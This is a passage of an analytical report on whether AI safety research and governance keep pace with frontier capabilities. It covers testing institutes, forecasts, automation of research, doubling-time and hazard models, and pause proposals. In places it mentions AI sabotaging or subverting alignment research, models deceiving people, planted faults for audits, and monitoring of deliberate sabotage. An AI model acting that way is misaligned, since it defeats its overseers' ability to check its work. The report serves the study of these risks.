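|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 88 | 86 | 85 | 87 |
| United Kingdom | 81 | 79 | 79 | 79 |

The scores hardly changed while frontier models changed enormously, and Oxford Insights altered some indicators between editions. The index covers AI ethics and regulation, but a strong technology industry and good digital services count for much more. The United States ranked first in all four years despite having no federal law on frontier models. A country could raise its score by using chatbots in its tax offices without becoming any better at finding out whether a new model is dangerous.

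### Testing capacity

That ability depends largely on government institutes that test models. The UK and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. A year later, nine countries and the EU formed an international network, although some members had no institute yet. The number of institutes is another input indicator, and their resources differ widely. AISI, the British institute, had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff by 2025. Congress provided up to $10 million for the American institute in 2024. Developers employ many more people than either institute. Glass.ai found 373 full-time safety staff at just four companies.

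Government testing institutes need access to models as much as they need money. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let the US AI Safety Institute test major models before and after release. The UK's AISI has had even deeper access in some cases, such as when it tested OpenAI's biosecurity safeguards. But developers grant this access voluntarily and can limit it.

Neither institute can stop a release. If AISI finds a universal jailbreak, the developer can still release the model. AISI's findings have influence when developers fix the weaknesses, and they give legislators evidence they would otherwise lack.

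| Body | Main source of access | What it can do about a problem |
|---|---|---|
| UK and US institutes | Agreements with developers | Advise the developer and publish findings |
| EU AI Office | Legal power to demand documents and evaluate models | Commission can order changes and impose fines |
| New York's new office | Reports that developers must file | Write further rules; the attorney general can seek penalties |
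| Illinois auditors, from 2028 | Legal right to documents needed for the audit | Report non-compliance; the attorney general can seek penalties |

The bodies that do the deepest technical testing therefore have no power to act on it, while the new American duties provide state officials with documents. New York's office may not receive enough information to judge a developer's claims, because developers send it summaries of their own risk assessments. The office has no public record yet, so its work can't be assessed. From January 2028, it must report to the governor and legislature using anonymised incident data.

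Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of administering its law, so the budget for that work can grow without a new appropriation. But money alone won't give the state's emergency management agency the expertise it needs to interpret risk assessments of frontier models, because it will be competing with the auditors, the institutes and the developers for the same small pool of specialists.

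## Forecasts and surveys of safety progress

Researchers, forecasters and developers have tried to predict how quickly safety will improve. The target dates for some of their forecasts have passed, so we can compare those forecasts with what happened.

### The 2022 robustness forecast

One piece of evidence that people overestimate safety progress comes from a tournament that Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned in 2021. Participants on Hypermind, a forecasting platform, predicted the best score that any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June 2022. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, compared their forecasts with the results:

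| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast | Result | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 | Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | Recognising small pictures altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

Steinhardt found it "somewhat worrying" that the robustness benchmark, the one closest to safety, was the only one to fall short of the forecast. But the shortfall was small. The robustness result fell within the forecasters' 90% interval, while the MATH and MMLU results fell outside theirs. If one of the four benchmarks fell short by chance, it would be the robustness one a quarter of the time.

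The cutoff date also mattered, because the 50.3% score on MATH was published on the day the forecasts resolved. The previous record was about 7%, so if the tournament had ended a day earlier, forecasters would have overestimated progress in mathematics by more points than progress in robustness.

CIFAR-10 is also a narrow test of safety because it covers image recognition, not the behaviour of language models. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) raised the record by 3 points but estimated that the leading methods could not solve the problem even with unlimited computing power. People score only about 90%, because roughly a tenth of the altered pictures no longer fit their labels. Other measures of safety have improved much faster. If forecasters had predicted how long AISI's experts would need to break Model B, they might well have underestimated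 progress.

Steinhardt's follow-up a year later, *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), scored only MATH and MMLU, so it provides no second data point on robustness. Forecasters also sometimes overestimate capability. AI 2027, the AI Futures Project's scenario of rapid AI progress, predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The group's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* reports that the actual score reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain.

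The follow-up changed Steinhardt's view of experts. In 2022 he thought, based on informal conversations, that they had underestimated progress even more than the forecasters had. But when AI experts made formal predictions with a small reward for accuracy, they did better than generalists with strong forecasting records. He suspects that the experts who chose to take part were better than average and put in more effort. Most expert statements about when alignment will be solved are still informal.

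### Amodei's target for interpretability

The best-known dated target in safety research is in Amodei's April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Anthropic's goal was that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei also said he would "bet strongly" that within 5–10 years (2030–2035), interpretability would reliably diagnose problems even in very advanced AI, which he called an "MRI for AI".

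Amodei thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, in which case the full MRI would come roughly three to nine years late. He argued that export controls on chips could give democracies a one- or two-year lead over China, and that they could use part of it for interpretability. Even a two-year lead would be shorter than the smallest gap of roughly three years.

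The essay doesn't set a test for the 2027 goal. It does describe the long-run aim as a "brain scan" that is very likely to find a wide range of problems, including deception, power-seeking and weaknesses to jailbreaks. A reasonable test of the nearer goal could work like this:

1. One group plants many kinds of fault in models close to the frontier, and leaves some models unaltered.
2. Auditors who don't know the faults examine all the models, with and without interpretability tools.
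3. The goal is met if the tools help auditors find more than half the kinds of fault, each in at least 90% of attempts, with few false alarms on the unaltered models.

The comparison in step 2 matters because auditors might find the faults just as well by talking to the model.

Published results are well short of this standard. In AuditBench, the best tool led to success in 58% of runs, and it didn't use the model's activations. Anthropic's pre-release audits in 2026 also missed serious misalignment. Newer tools such as the Jacobian lens may do better, but the only AuditBench results predate them. If "by 2027" means the start of the year, Anthropic will almost certainly miss the goal. If it means the end of the year, the company has about a year left and needs a large improvement.

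Meeting the goal would still leave a lot of risk. Suppose a model has ten serious problems and a scan finds each one 90% of the time. The scan would find nine on average, but it would find all ten only 35% of the time if its misses are independent.

### When will alignment be solved?

Few surveys ask when AI alignment will be solved. One early attempt took place in the summer of 2022, when fourteen people met in London to discuss AI safety. They drew their expected dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, and the organisers then asked when alignment would be solved. Very few had ever estimated this, and those who answered gave dates no later than 2037.

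The organisers used this to estimate the probability that a solution would arrive before AGI. They treated the date of a solution as a normal distribution with a mean of 2037 and a standard deviation of 10 years, and compared it with a public AGI forecast from Metaculus, a forecasting platform. The solution came first 59% of the time. They assumed the standard deviation rather than calculating it from the answers.

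If the AGI date is also normally distributed and the two dates are independent, the probability that alignment comes first is

P = Φ((μ_A − μ_S) / √(σ_A² + σ_S²))

Here μ_A and μ_S are the mean dates for AGI and the solution, σ_A and σ_S are their standard deviations, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. With both standard deviations at 10 years, a mean AGI date of 2040 gives 58%, close to the organisers' figure, while 2030 gives 31%. The estimate therefore depends at least as much on when AGI arrives as on how fast safety improves.

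A reader objected that the dates are unlikely to be independent. For example, AI systems capable enough to bring AGI closer might also speed up alignment research. With a correlation of 0.5, the 58% rises to 62% and the 31% falls to 24%, because dates that tend to move together are more likely to stay in their expected order.

The organisers also asked for help defining "solved". They suggested asking 15 recognised experts how likely a proposed solution would be to make advanced AI increase human flourishing, assuming no malevolent interference. The solution would pass if the average estimate exceeded a threshold of 75%, 85% or 95%. But averages can hide serious disagreement. If 14 experts are certain of success and one is certain of failure, the average is 93%, which passes the 75% and 85% thresholds.

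Some researchers reject the idea of an endpoint, as the title of *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) shows. Surveys should therefore let people answer "never" and include those answers in the median. If 60% of respondents gave dates that followed the London distribution and 40% answered "never", the median of the dates alone would be 2037, but the median of all the answers would be about 2047.

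Larger surveys mostly cover AI's capabilities and effects. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047. It also covers the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. In 2025, a quarter of that panel put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem (one of a short list of famous mathematics problems) by 2040 at 81% or more, while another quarter put it at 30% or less. If experts disagree this much about an event that is easy to recognise, a single date for solving alignment would hide even more disagreement.

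Official timetables are the closest thing to dated forecasts for AI regulation. The EU's timetables for its AI standards and its duties for high-risk AI systems both proved too optimistic.

### Who makes the forecasts

People who know alignment research well often chose the field because AI worried them. Surveying a broader group reduces this selection bias but brings in people who know less about alignment. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, only 9% in AI safety. Of all respondents, 47% said they knew the alignment problem "well" or "fairly well". Most were unfamiliar with scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems on work that people can't easily check. Safety researchers knew these ideas better but were slightly less familiar with empirical machine learning.

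Selection affects forecasters too. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes one survey as tracking "something akin to an 'AI 2027 worldview'", in which automated AI research leads to a surge in capabilities and serious risks. People with this outlook may expect safety to fall behind partly because they expect capabilities to grow fast. The survey's respondents predicted a SWE-bench Verified score of 88% by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81%.

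A good track record doesn't remove the problem. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, Sempere (2023) notes that his forecasting group, Samotsvety, expected more transformative change from AI than the forecasters the Forecasting Research Institute picked for a survey on existential risk. He also points out that track records can reward people for ignoring rare disasters. If a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year, it won't happen in about 82% of ten-year periods, and in those periods a forecaster who always says 0% will look better than one who says 2%.

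Surveys of AI researchers may also attract those who are most hopeful about their field, and the wording of a question can substantially change the answers. Moving every answer in one direction therefore cannot correct a forecast of safety progress.

Developers have inside knowledge of safety progress, but they also have a stake in how it is forecast. Predicting that reliable interpretability will arrive soon can reassure regulators and attract researchers. In the same essay, Amodei was recruiting for Anthropic's interpretability team, and he expected the company to gain a commercial advantage from its work. But he also called it "basically unacceptable" for people to know nothing about how such powerful systems work, and a company that only wanted to reassure would be unlikely to write that. A developer can also influence whether it appears to meet its own target, for example by deciding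 later which problems count as "most". The safest remedy is to agree before the deadline on the test and who will run it.

### Wehner's ranking of research areas

Past rates of safety progress may be a poor guide if AI systems take over much of the research. Existing forecasts of this change usually treat AI research as one activity. For example, domain experts surveyed by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 20% chance that AI research would become three times as fast by 2029, and forecasters with strong records gave 8%. Jan Wehner instead compares research areas in *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* (Wehner, 2026). He predicts that most capability research will become ten times as fast as it is with current tools before most safety research does.

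To see why the order matters, suppose capability research reaches ten times today's pace in 2030 and safety research does so in 2032. In those two years, capability research would make 20 years' worth of progress at today's pace, and safety research would make two years' worth.

Wehner chose five areas of each kind and scored them from 1 to 10 on seven factors, where a higher score means AI can speed up the area more easily. He also asked Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT for scores, and gave his own judgment a weight of 62.5% against 37.5% for theirs. Each area's total is a weighted average:

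score = Σ w_f x_f / Σ w_f

Here x_f is the area's score on factor f and w_f is that factor's weight. The two factors with the largest weight (2.5 each) are how clearly researchers can tell whether an idea worked and how far progress depends on labour instead of computing power. The others are how much the work relies on engineering instead of insight (1.5), task length (1.0), companies' incentives (0.5), the risk of sabotage by misaligned AI (0.4) and available data (0.2).

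| Research area | Kind | Clear feedback | Limited by labour | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software that helps models act as agents | Capability | 7.5 | 6.6 | 7.4 |
| Training and running models efficiently | Capability | 9.1 | 5.3 | 7.1 |
| Data generation | Capability | 6.0 | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| Post-training | Capability | 7.4 | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Safety | 3.6 | 7.6 | 5.9 |
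| AI control (limiting the harm a misaligned model can do) | Safety | 4.4 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Interpretability | Safety | 3.9 | 7.9 | 5.5 |
| Better algorithms for pre-training | Capability | 7.5 | 2.1 | 5.4 |
| Scalable oversight | Safety | 3.9 | 6.8 | 4.8 |
| Alignment theory | Safety | 1.4 | 10.0 | 4.0 |

Capability areas average 6.45 and safety areas 5.21. Wehner spent about a week on the estimate and asks readers to take it lightly because he is uncertain about both the scores and the weights. The result holds under some large changes. The weight on labour, the one factor that strongly favours safety research, would have to rise from 2.5 to about 5.4 to make the two averages equal. But removing the feedback factor would shrink the gap from 1.24 points to 0.08, so the forecast depends mainly on the claim that safety research has worse feedback.

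The case for that claim is strong. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, capability researchers can usually measure the property they want, while alignment researchers can't safely put a model in a position to cause serious harm and see what it does, so they have to rely on proxies and judge how informative those proxies are. The same paper gives a reason to think that ten times as many alignment papers could contain much less than ten times as much reliable knowledge. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

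*Can we safely automate alignment research* is more hopeful. It argues that AI could do a huge amount of the alignment work that people can check with experiments or formal methods, and that this work could help people safely automate the rest. The August 2026 study of automated alignment researchers supports the first claim, because its agents quickly reduced failures that had good benchmarks, but it doesn't test the second.

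One reader objected that Wehner had left out how much an area benefits from a large quantity of work. Wehner agreed that this factor favours data generation and AI control, and said it also favours tests for dangerous capabilities. Two of these are safety areas, so leaving it out may have made safety look slightly worse. Another reader pointed out that capability research receives more funding, which Wehner's low weight on company incentives may understate. Wehner also notes that a single advance in AI could speed up all ten areas at almost the same time, in which case their order would matter little. His scores don't predict dates, so they don't show whether a gap of 1.24 points means two months or two years.

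### Measuring automation directly

Companies could replace some of this guesswork with data. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for how far AI has automated AI research and the effects of that automation. Some compare safety research with capability research. Others concern the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets.

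| What companies would measure | What it could reveal | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| AI's scores on safety and capability research tasks | Which kind of research AI is learning to do faster | Most current tests cover software engineering |
| Trials of people alone, AI alone and both together | How much AI helps with each kind of research | Expensive, and later trials may use people with different skills |
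| Staff estimates of their own speed-up | Whether safety teams gain less than other teams | People can misjudge how much AI helps them |
| Share of deliberate sabotage that monitoring catches | Capacity for oversight | Researchers order the sabotage, so it doesn't show how often AI would attempt it unprompted |
| Defects in AI-written work at each level of review | Whether oversight is good enough | Companies must track each piece of work and how people reviewed it |
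| Attempts by AI to subvert research | Whether the need for oversight is growing | Companies must define an attempt and be able to detect it |

The oversight gap can grow even while companies do more oversight. Suppose AI systems make 1,000 changes a week to a company's code and people review 600 of them. A year later, the systems make 5,000 changes a week and people review 1,500. People now review 2.5 times as many changes, but if every change needs a review, the gap has grown almost ninefold, from 400 changes a week to 3,500.

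Staff surveys are probably the quickest way to start comparing how much automation speeds up safety and capability research. If safety teams report working 1.5 times as fast with automation and pre-training teams report 2.5 times, automation appears to favour capability research. But Wehner cites METR's finding that such estimates can be very wrong, and a constant bias would cancel out of the comparison only if both teams shared it. Trials would be more reliable, though Chan and colleagues expect them to take significantly more effort.

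Publication could also bias the results. Chan and colleagues expect companies to share strong scores willingly, while weak scores may go unreported. They recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, and suggest four metrics for it: AI's role in high-stakes decisions, attempts at subversion, how companies use their computing power, and its share of research spending. None directly compares the speed-ups in safety and capability research. Companies would make that comparison themselves, and governments might never see the results.

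## Combining the rates, and how uncertain the result is

Even if companies published the speed of both kinds of research, someone would still have to combine the two rates to find out whether readiness is rising or falling. The simplest model uses two doubling times. Suppose the requirement R doubles every Tc months and the safety measure S doubles every Ts months. After t months, their ratio is

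R/S = (R₀/S₀) × 2^(t/Tc − t/Ts)

where R₀ and S₀ are the starting values. A ratio above 1 is a shortfall. If Tc is shorter than Ts, the ratio doubles every

1 / (1/Tc − 1/Ts)

months. With Tc = 4 and Ts = 12, that is 1 / (3/12 − 1/12) = 6 months. In two years, the requirement grows 64-fold, safety grows fourfold, and the ratio grows 16-fold.

Both inputs are illustrative. Four months is close to recent estimates for the time horizon, but that measures capability, not the requirement. Twelve months is just a round number.

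### When the sign changes

If safety doubles faster than the requirement, the formula gives a negative number, and its size is the time the ratio takes to halve. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* gives capability doubling times of seven months for software development and five for cybersecurity, so four to seven months is a reasonable range for Tc. The range for Ts is much wider. Technical safety staff doubled in about three years, while the 40-fold safeguard result would imply a doubling time of about a month. The table uses illustrative values between these extremes.

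| Safety doubles every | Tc = 4 months | Tc = 5 months | Tc = 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Ratio halves every 12 months | Halves every 7.5 months | Halves every 5.3 months |
| 6 months | Doubles every 12 months | Doubles every 30 months | Halves every 42 months |
| 12 months | Doubles every 6 months | Doubles every 8.6 months | Doubles every 17 months |
| 36 months | Doubles every 4.5 months | Doubles every 5.8 months | Doubles every 8.7 months |

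If safety doubles every six months, it falls behind capabilities under the cybersecurity estimate but gains on them under the software estimate. Small errors matter most in cases like this, where the two rates are close. When safety grows slowly, its exact rate hardly matters. For example, if capabilities double every 4 months (Tc = 4), lengthening safety's doubling time from 12 months to 36 only shortens the ratio's doubling time from 6 months to 4.5.

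The direction of change also doesn't show whether safety is adequate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a widening gap can stay within an acceptable margin for some time, while a constant gap may already be unacceptable. If safety starts at four times the requirement, and the requirement doubles relative to safety every six months, the requirement catches up after a year. If safety starts at half the requirement and both grow equally fast, safety stays inadequate. Nobody knows the starting ratio for any serious risk from frontier models.

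### Testing the assumptions

In the model, the requirement is proportional to measured capability. A more general version makes it proportional to C^β, where C is capability and β is how strongly the requirement responds to it. The requirement then doubles every Tc/β months. If capability doubles every 4 months (Tc = 4) and safety every 12 (Ts = 12), safety keeps pace when β is 1/3. When β is 2, the ratio of requirement to safety doubles every 2.4 months. The right value of β probably differs between risks, and no one has published a measurement of it for any of them.

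The two quantities also need comparable units. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gets around this problem by expressing both as changes in hazard, the chance per month of an irreversible loss of human control over AI, given that it hasn't happened yet. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a developer that divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research:

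hazard = (h(F) + k(F) × pace) × e^(−S)

Here F is capability. It is 0 when AI fully automates software engineering and 1 when AI outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. h(F) is the danger of operating a model at capability F, and k(F) is the danger of each further step in capability. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding ln 2 to S halves the hazard.

The units now match, but the numbers are judgments. Gan takes them from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which estimates that going from F = 0 to F = 1 takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe if nobody slows down. It estimates a 40% chance under a regime in which outside assessors judge each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan assumes that this regime works like a 12-month pause at the start, and calculates how productive safety research must be for the pause to lower the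 chance from 75% to 40%. On these assumptions, a month of research removes 8.3% of all later hazard, which halves it about every eight months.

The scenario also shows how assuming smooth progress can go wrong. Without any safety knowledge, the hazard would rise from 0.0047 to 5.6 a month. (A hazard can exceed 1 because it is a rate, not a probability.) That is about ten doublings in 18 months, or one every 1.8 months on average. If safety knowledge halves the hazard every eight months, the simple formula predicts that the remaining hazard doubles every 2.3 months, which matches the rise to 1.2 a month in Gan's full simulation.

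But this average doesn't show when the danger arises. Capability rises slowly for a year, then covers the upper half of its range in the last three months, which account for three-quarters of the total danger. A trend fitted to the first year would badly underestimate what followed.

### If safety depends on a few discoveries

Safety may not have a doubling time. Some problems might need a new idea, and until somebody has it, more papers and staff bring little protection. Other work might have to happen in order because each step depends on the last. *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* discusses whether alignment needs 10 to 30 years of research that people can't do in parallel.

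Suppose a research programme contains A years of work that must happen in sequence and B years that N equally productive teams can share. It takes

A + B/N

years. With A = 5 and B = 15, one team needs 20 years and ten teams need 6.5. A hundred teams still need slightly more than five. AI researchers could shorten the sequence itself if they think faster than people, but they can't remove waiting time for experiments that have to run for months.

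Discoveries are also hard to predict. If they arrive at random, one every two years on average, the chance of at least three is 8% within two years and 32% within four. An indicator could stay flat for years and then jump. A trend fitted to the flat part would show no progress, even if researchers were close to an answer.

The evidence fits a mixture of the two pictures. Automated researchers reduced ten known failures within days, so improvement on well-defined faults can be fairly steady. Supervising systems whose work people can't judge is more likely to need discoveries. If it does, a good average rate for the first kind of problem would be little help in predicting when the second will be solved.

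### Mean, minimum or product

Readiness has several components, and the rule for combining them can matter more than the measurements. For example, three hypothetical safeguards might stop 90%, 80% and 50% of dangerous attempts. The third column below shows what happens when the best one improves to 99%.

| Rule | Result | After the improvement | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 73% | 76% | A rough summary of unrelated parts |
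| Minimum | 50% | 50% | A chain with one weak link that an attacker can find |
| Product of the success rates | 36% | 40% | Independent steps that must all work |
| 1 minus the product of the failure rates | 99% | 99.9% | Independent layers, any of which can stop the attempt |

The same safeguards can therefore score anywhere from 36% to 99%. If the three layers fail independently, an attempt gets through only when all of them fail, which happens 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1% of the time. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend this kind of design, which engineers call defence in depth. But if the layers all miss the same attempts, they stop only 90%.

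The rule also changes the growth rate. If three independent layers each halve their failure rate every 36 months, the combined failure rate halves every 12 months. In a chain, progress is only as fast as at the weakest link, so the same measurements could give a Ts of 36 months instead of 12.

Technical safety and governance mostly depend on each other. Audits, for example, do little unless a method works and developers have to use it. The minimum of the two is therefore a better starting point than the mean for estimating overall readiness. A developer's filters and monitors are more like layers, since one can catch what another misses.

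### Which errors more data would reduce

| Source of error | Effect on the estimated rate | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Few data points | Makes the rate imprecise | More readings, especially over a longer period |
| Changed tests | Can look like progress or decline | Running old and new models on the same test |
| Selective publication | Usually makes progress look better | Reporting every result, including those for unreleased models |
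| Dependence between indicators | Makes agreement look stronger than it is | Indicators with different methods and sources |
| AI takes over the research | Makes past rates a poor guide | Early measurements of how much AI speeds up each kind of research |
| Unknown finish line | Leaves the required level undefined | Evidence on how much protection prevents how much harm |

More readings of the same kind reliably fix only the first problem. If the typical error in the logarithm of a reading is s, and the errors are independent, the standard error of a growth rate is

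s / √Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

where tᵢ is the date of each reading and t̄ is their average date. Two readings two years apart give 0.71s. Taking one every three months over the same two years, nine in all, gives 0.52s. Just two readings four years apart give 0.35s. A longer record helps more than a denser one, but testers are also more likely to change the test during it.

Adding indicators helps less than one might expect when they share errors. If every pair of n equally noisy indicators has errors with a correlation of ρ, they are worth only

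n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, ten indicators are worth 1.8, and even a hundred are worth fewer than two.

Past data can't fully settle what happens once AI does most of the research. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps build its successors. If AI doubles the speed of both capability and safety progress, Tc falls from 4 months to 2 and Ts falls from 12 months to 6. The ratio then doubles every 3 months instead of every 6, which leaves less time to respond even though both sped up equally.

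Automation may also speed up safety research less than other AI research, because feedback in safety research is weaker. Chan and colleagues add that institutions may not speed up at all, but they also note that AI agents leave detailed logs, which makes their work easier to audit than people's, and that automation could give researchers more time for oversight.

Anthropic and OpenAI have each set a threshold for unusually fast progress, and crossing either would be a good reason to stop extrapolating from older data. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares Anthropic's threshold, a doubling of the usual pace, with OpenAI's, a fivefold increase that lasts several months. From the same baseline, twice the usual pace for a year adds as much extra progress as five times the pace for three months.

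The rates would be much more useful with a defined endpoint, as Gan's scenario illustrates. The scenario caps the hazard at 4.9% a month across three companies and allows a delay of at most 12 months. Without protection, the final model's hazard is 57 times the cap, so safety research has to halve it 5.8 times. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months. The total is about 17 months, and the developer has 30 months.

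If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both limits. Gan shows that one policy meets them at 0.69, by learning first and then following the original development path a year late. Between 0.57 and 0.69, it is unknown whether any policy can meet both. A regulator would therefore gain more from measuring the productivity of safety research by the harm it prevents than from counting papers again.

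### What an extra year or two would buy

Amodei argues that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to advance alignment. He would also use the time for interpretability, testing and more careful operations, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In the gap model, holding capability constant for P months multiplies safety at that capability by 2^(P/Ts). The inputs below are again illustrative.

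| How safety improves | One extra year | Two extra years |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly, doubling every 36 months | 1.3 times as much safety | 1.6 times |
| Fast, doubling every 6 months | 4 times | 16 times |
| Through one missing discovery, with an average wait of 5 years | 18% chance of finding it | 33% chance |
| Through two such discoveries, one after the other | 2% chance of finding both | 6% chance |

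Amodei's claim is easily right under the fast rate. Under the slow rate, the extra time helps, but not dramatically. If safety depends on discoveries, they may not come in the extra time, though with stakes this high it may still be worth taking the chance.

The delay needed to close a shortfall completely is Ts × log₂(R/S), where Ts is the time safety takes to double and R/S is the size of the shortfall. A 16-fold shortfall takes two years to close if safety doubles every six months and 12 years if it doubles every 36 months. This helps explain a disagreement between Amodei and the AI Futures Project. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk "very small" would take many years of slowdown. Both could be right, since greatly reducing a risk is much easier than making it very small.

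Gan's formula allows the same comparison in probabilities. If a developer pauses for P months at the start, continues its usual safety research and doesn't add computing power in the meantime, the total hazard is approximately

1.386 × e^(−0.086aP)

plus a little for the danger of operating the existing model. Here a is the productivity of safety research relative to Gan's assumption. A total hazard H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). Other values of a and P give the following results, all starting from 75%:

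| Productivity of safety research (a) | Hazard halves every | After a 12-month pause | After a 24-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | 76% | 76% |
| 0.5 | 16 months | 57% | 41% |
| 1 | 8 months | 40% | 18% |
| 2 | 4 months | 17% | 4% |

The 40% is an input to the model, so it isn't evidence that a year's pause would work that well. The starting point is also disputed. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the chance of catastrophe were 5% to 10%. Starting from 10% with a = 1, a one-year pause would leave about 4%. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* rightly urges readers to examine the assumptions behind seemingly precise probabilities like these. Comparing the table's rows is more informative than reading any single cell.

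Slowing down can increase the risk of catastrophe if safety research achieves nothing. In Gan's scenario, limiting the share of computing power for capability research then raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the developer spends longer operating dangerous models. An early pause while computing power keeps growing lowers it by 4.7 points, because the developer later passes through the dangerous capability levels faster. This second result assumes that a fast step is no more dangerous than a slow one. Many people who worry about a sudden catch-up after a pause would reject that assumption.

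### Does safety research need the newer models?

A common objection to slowing down is that researchers can't study faults that only stronger models have. *The Checklist*, an essay on what success at AI safety would involve, says its author's organisation depends on access to frontier technology for much of its safety work. Amodei makes a similar argument about 2023. He thinks a pause made little sense then because models couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree. He thinks it makes more sense now because researchers can learn so much from current models.

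The objection is weaker against a pause in capability research than against a ban on using existing models. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a companion to Gan's paper, assumes that safety research continues during such a pause, so researchers could keep studying the strongest model already built.

Gan also tests a case in which safety research triples in productivity as models improve. Pausing at the start is still best if early knowledge stays useful for later models. If half of that knowledge is lost, the best time to pause moves to month 9 of 18. Waiting until then cuts the probability of catastrophe by 48 percentage points, compared with 45 for pausing immediately. In this scenario, the objection therefore affects when to pause more than whether to pause. It would be much stronger if a necessary discovery depended on a fault that no existing model has.

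### How much delay the proposals would produce

Amodei doesn't want a complete stop. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" but wants development to slow down. One of his proposals is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer can use a much more capable model to improve the next ones. Lifland's projections suggest that this and two smaller measures would buy far less than a year:

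| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

A six-week delay to one large training run, with other research continuing, would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the actual delay would be slightly longer. All these projections come from the AI Futures Project's own model and have wide error ranges.

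If safety doubles every 12 months, a five-month delay increases it by a third. Amodei's year or two of delay would require much stronger measures, and competitors limit how long one country can apply them alone. Gan reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading developers halted. A second year would therefore probably require the rival to slow down too.
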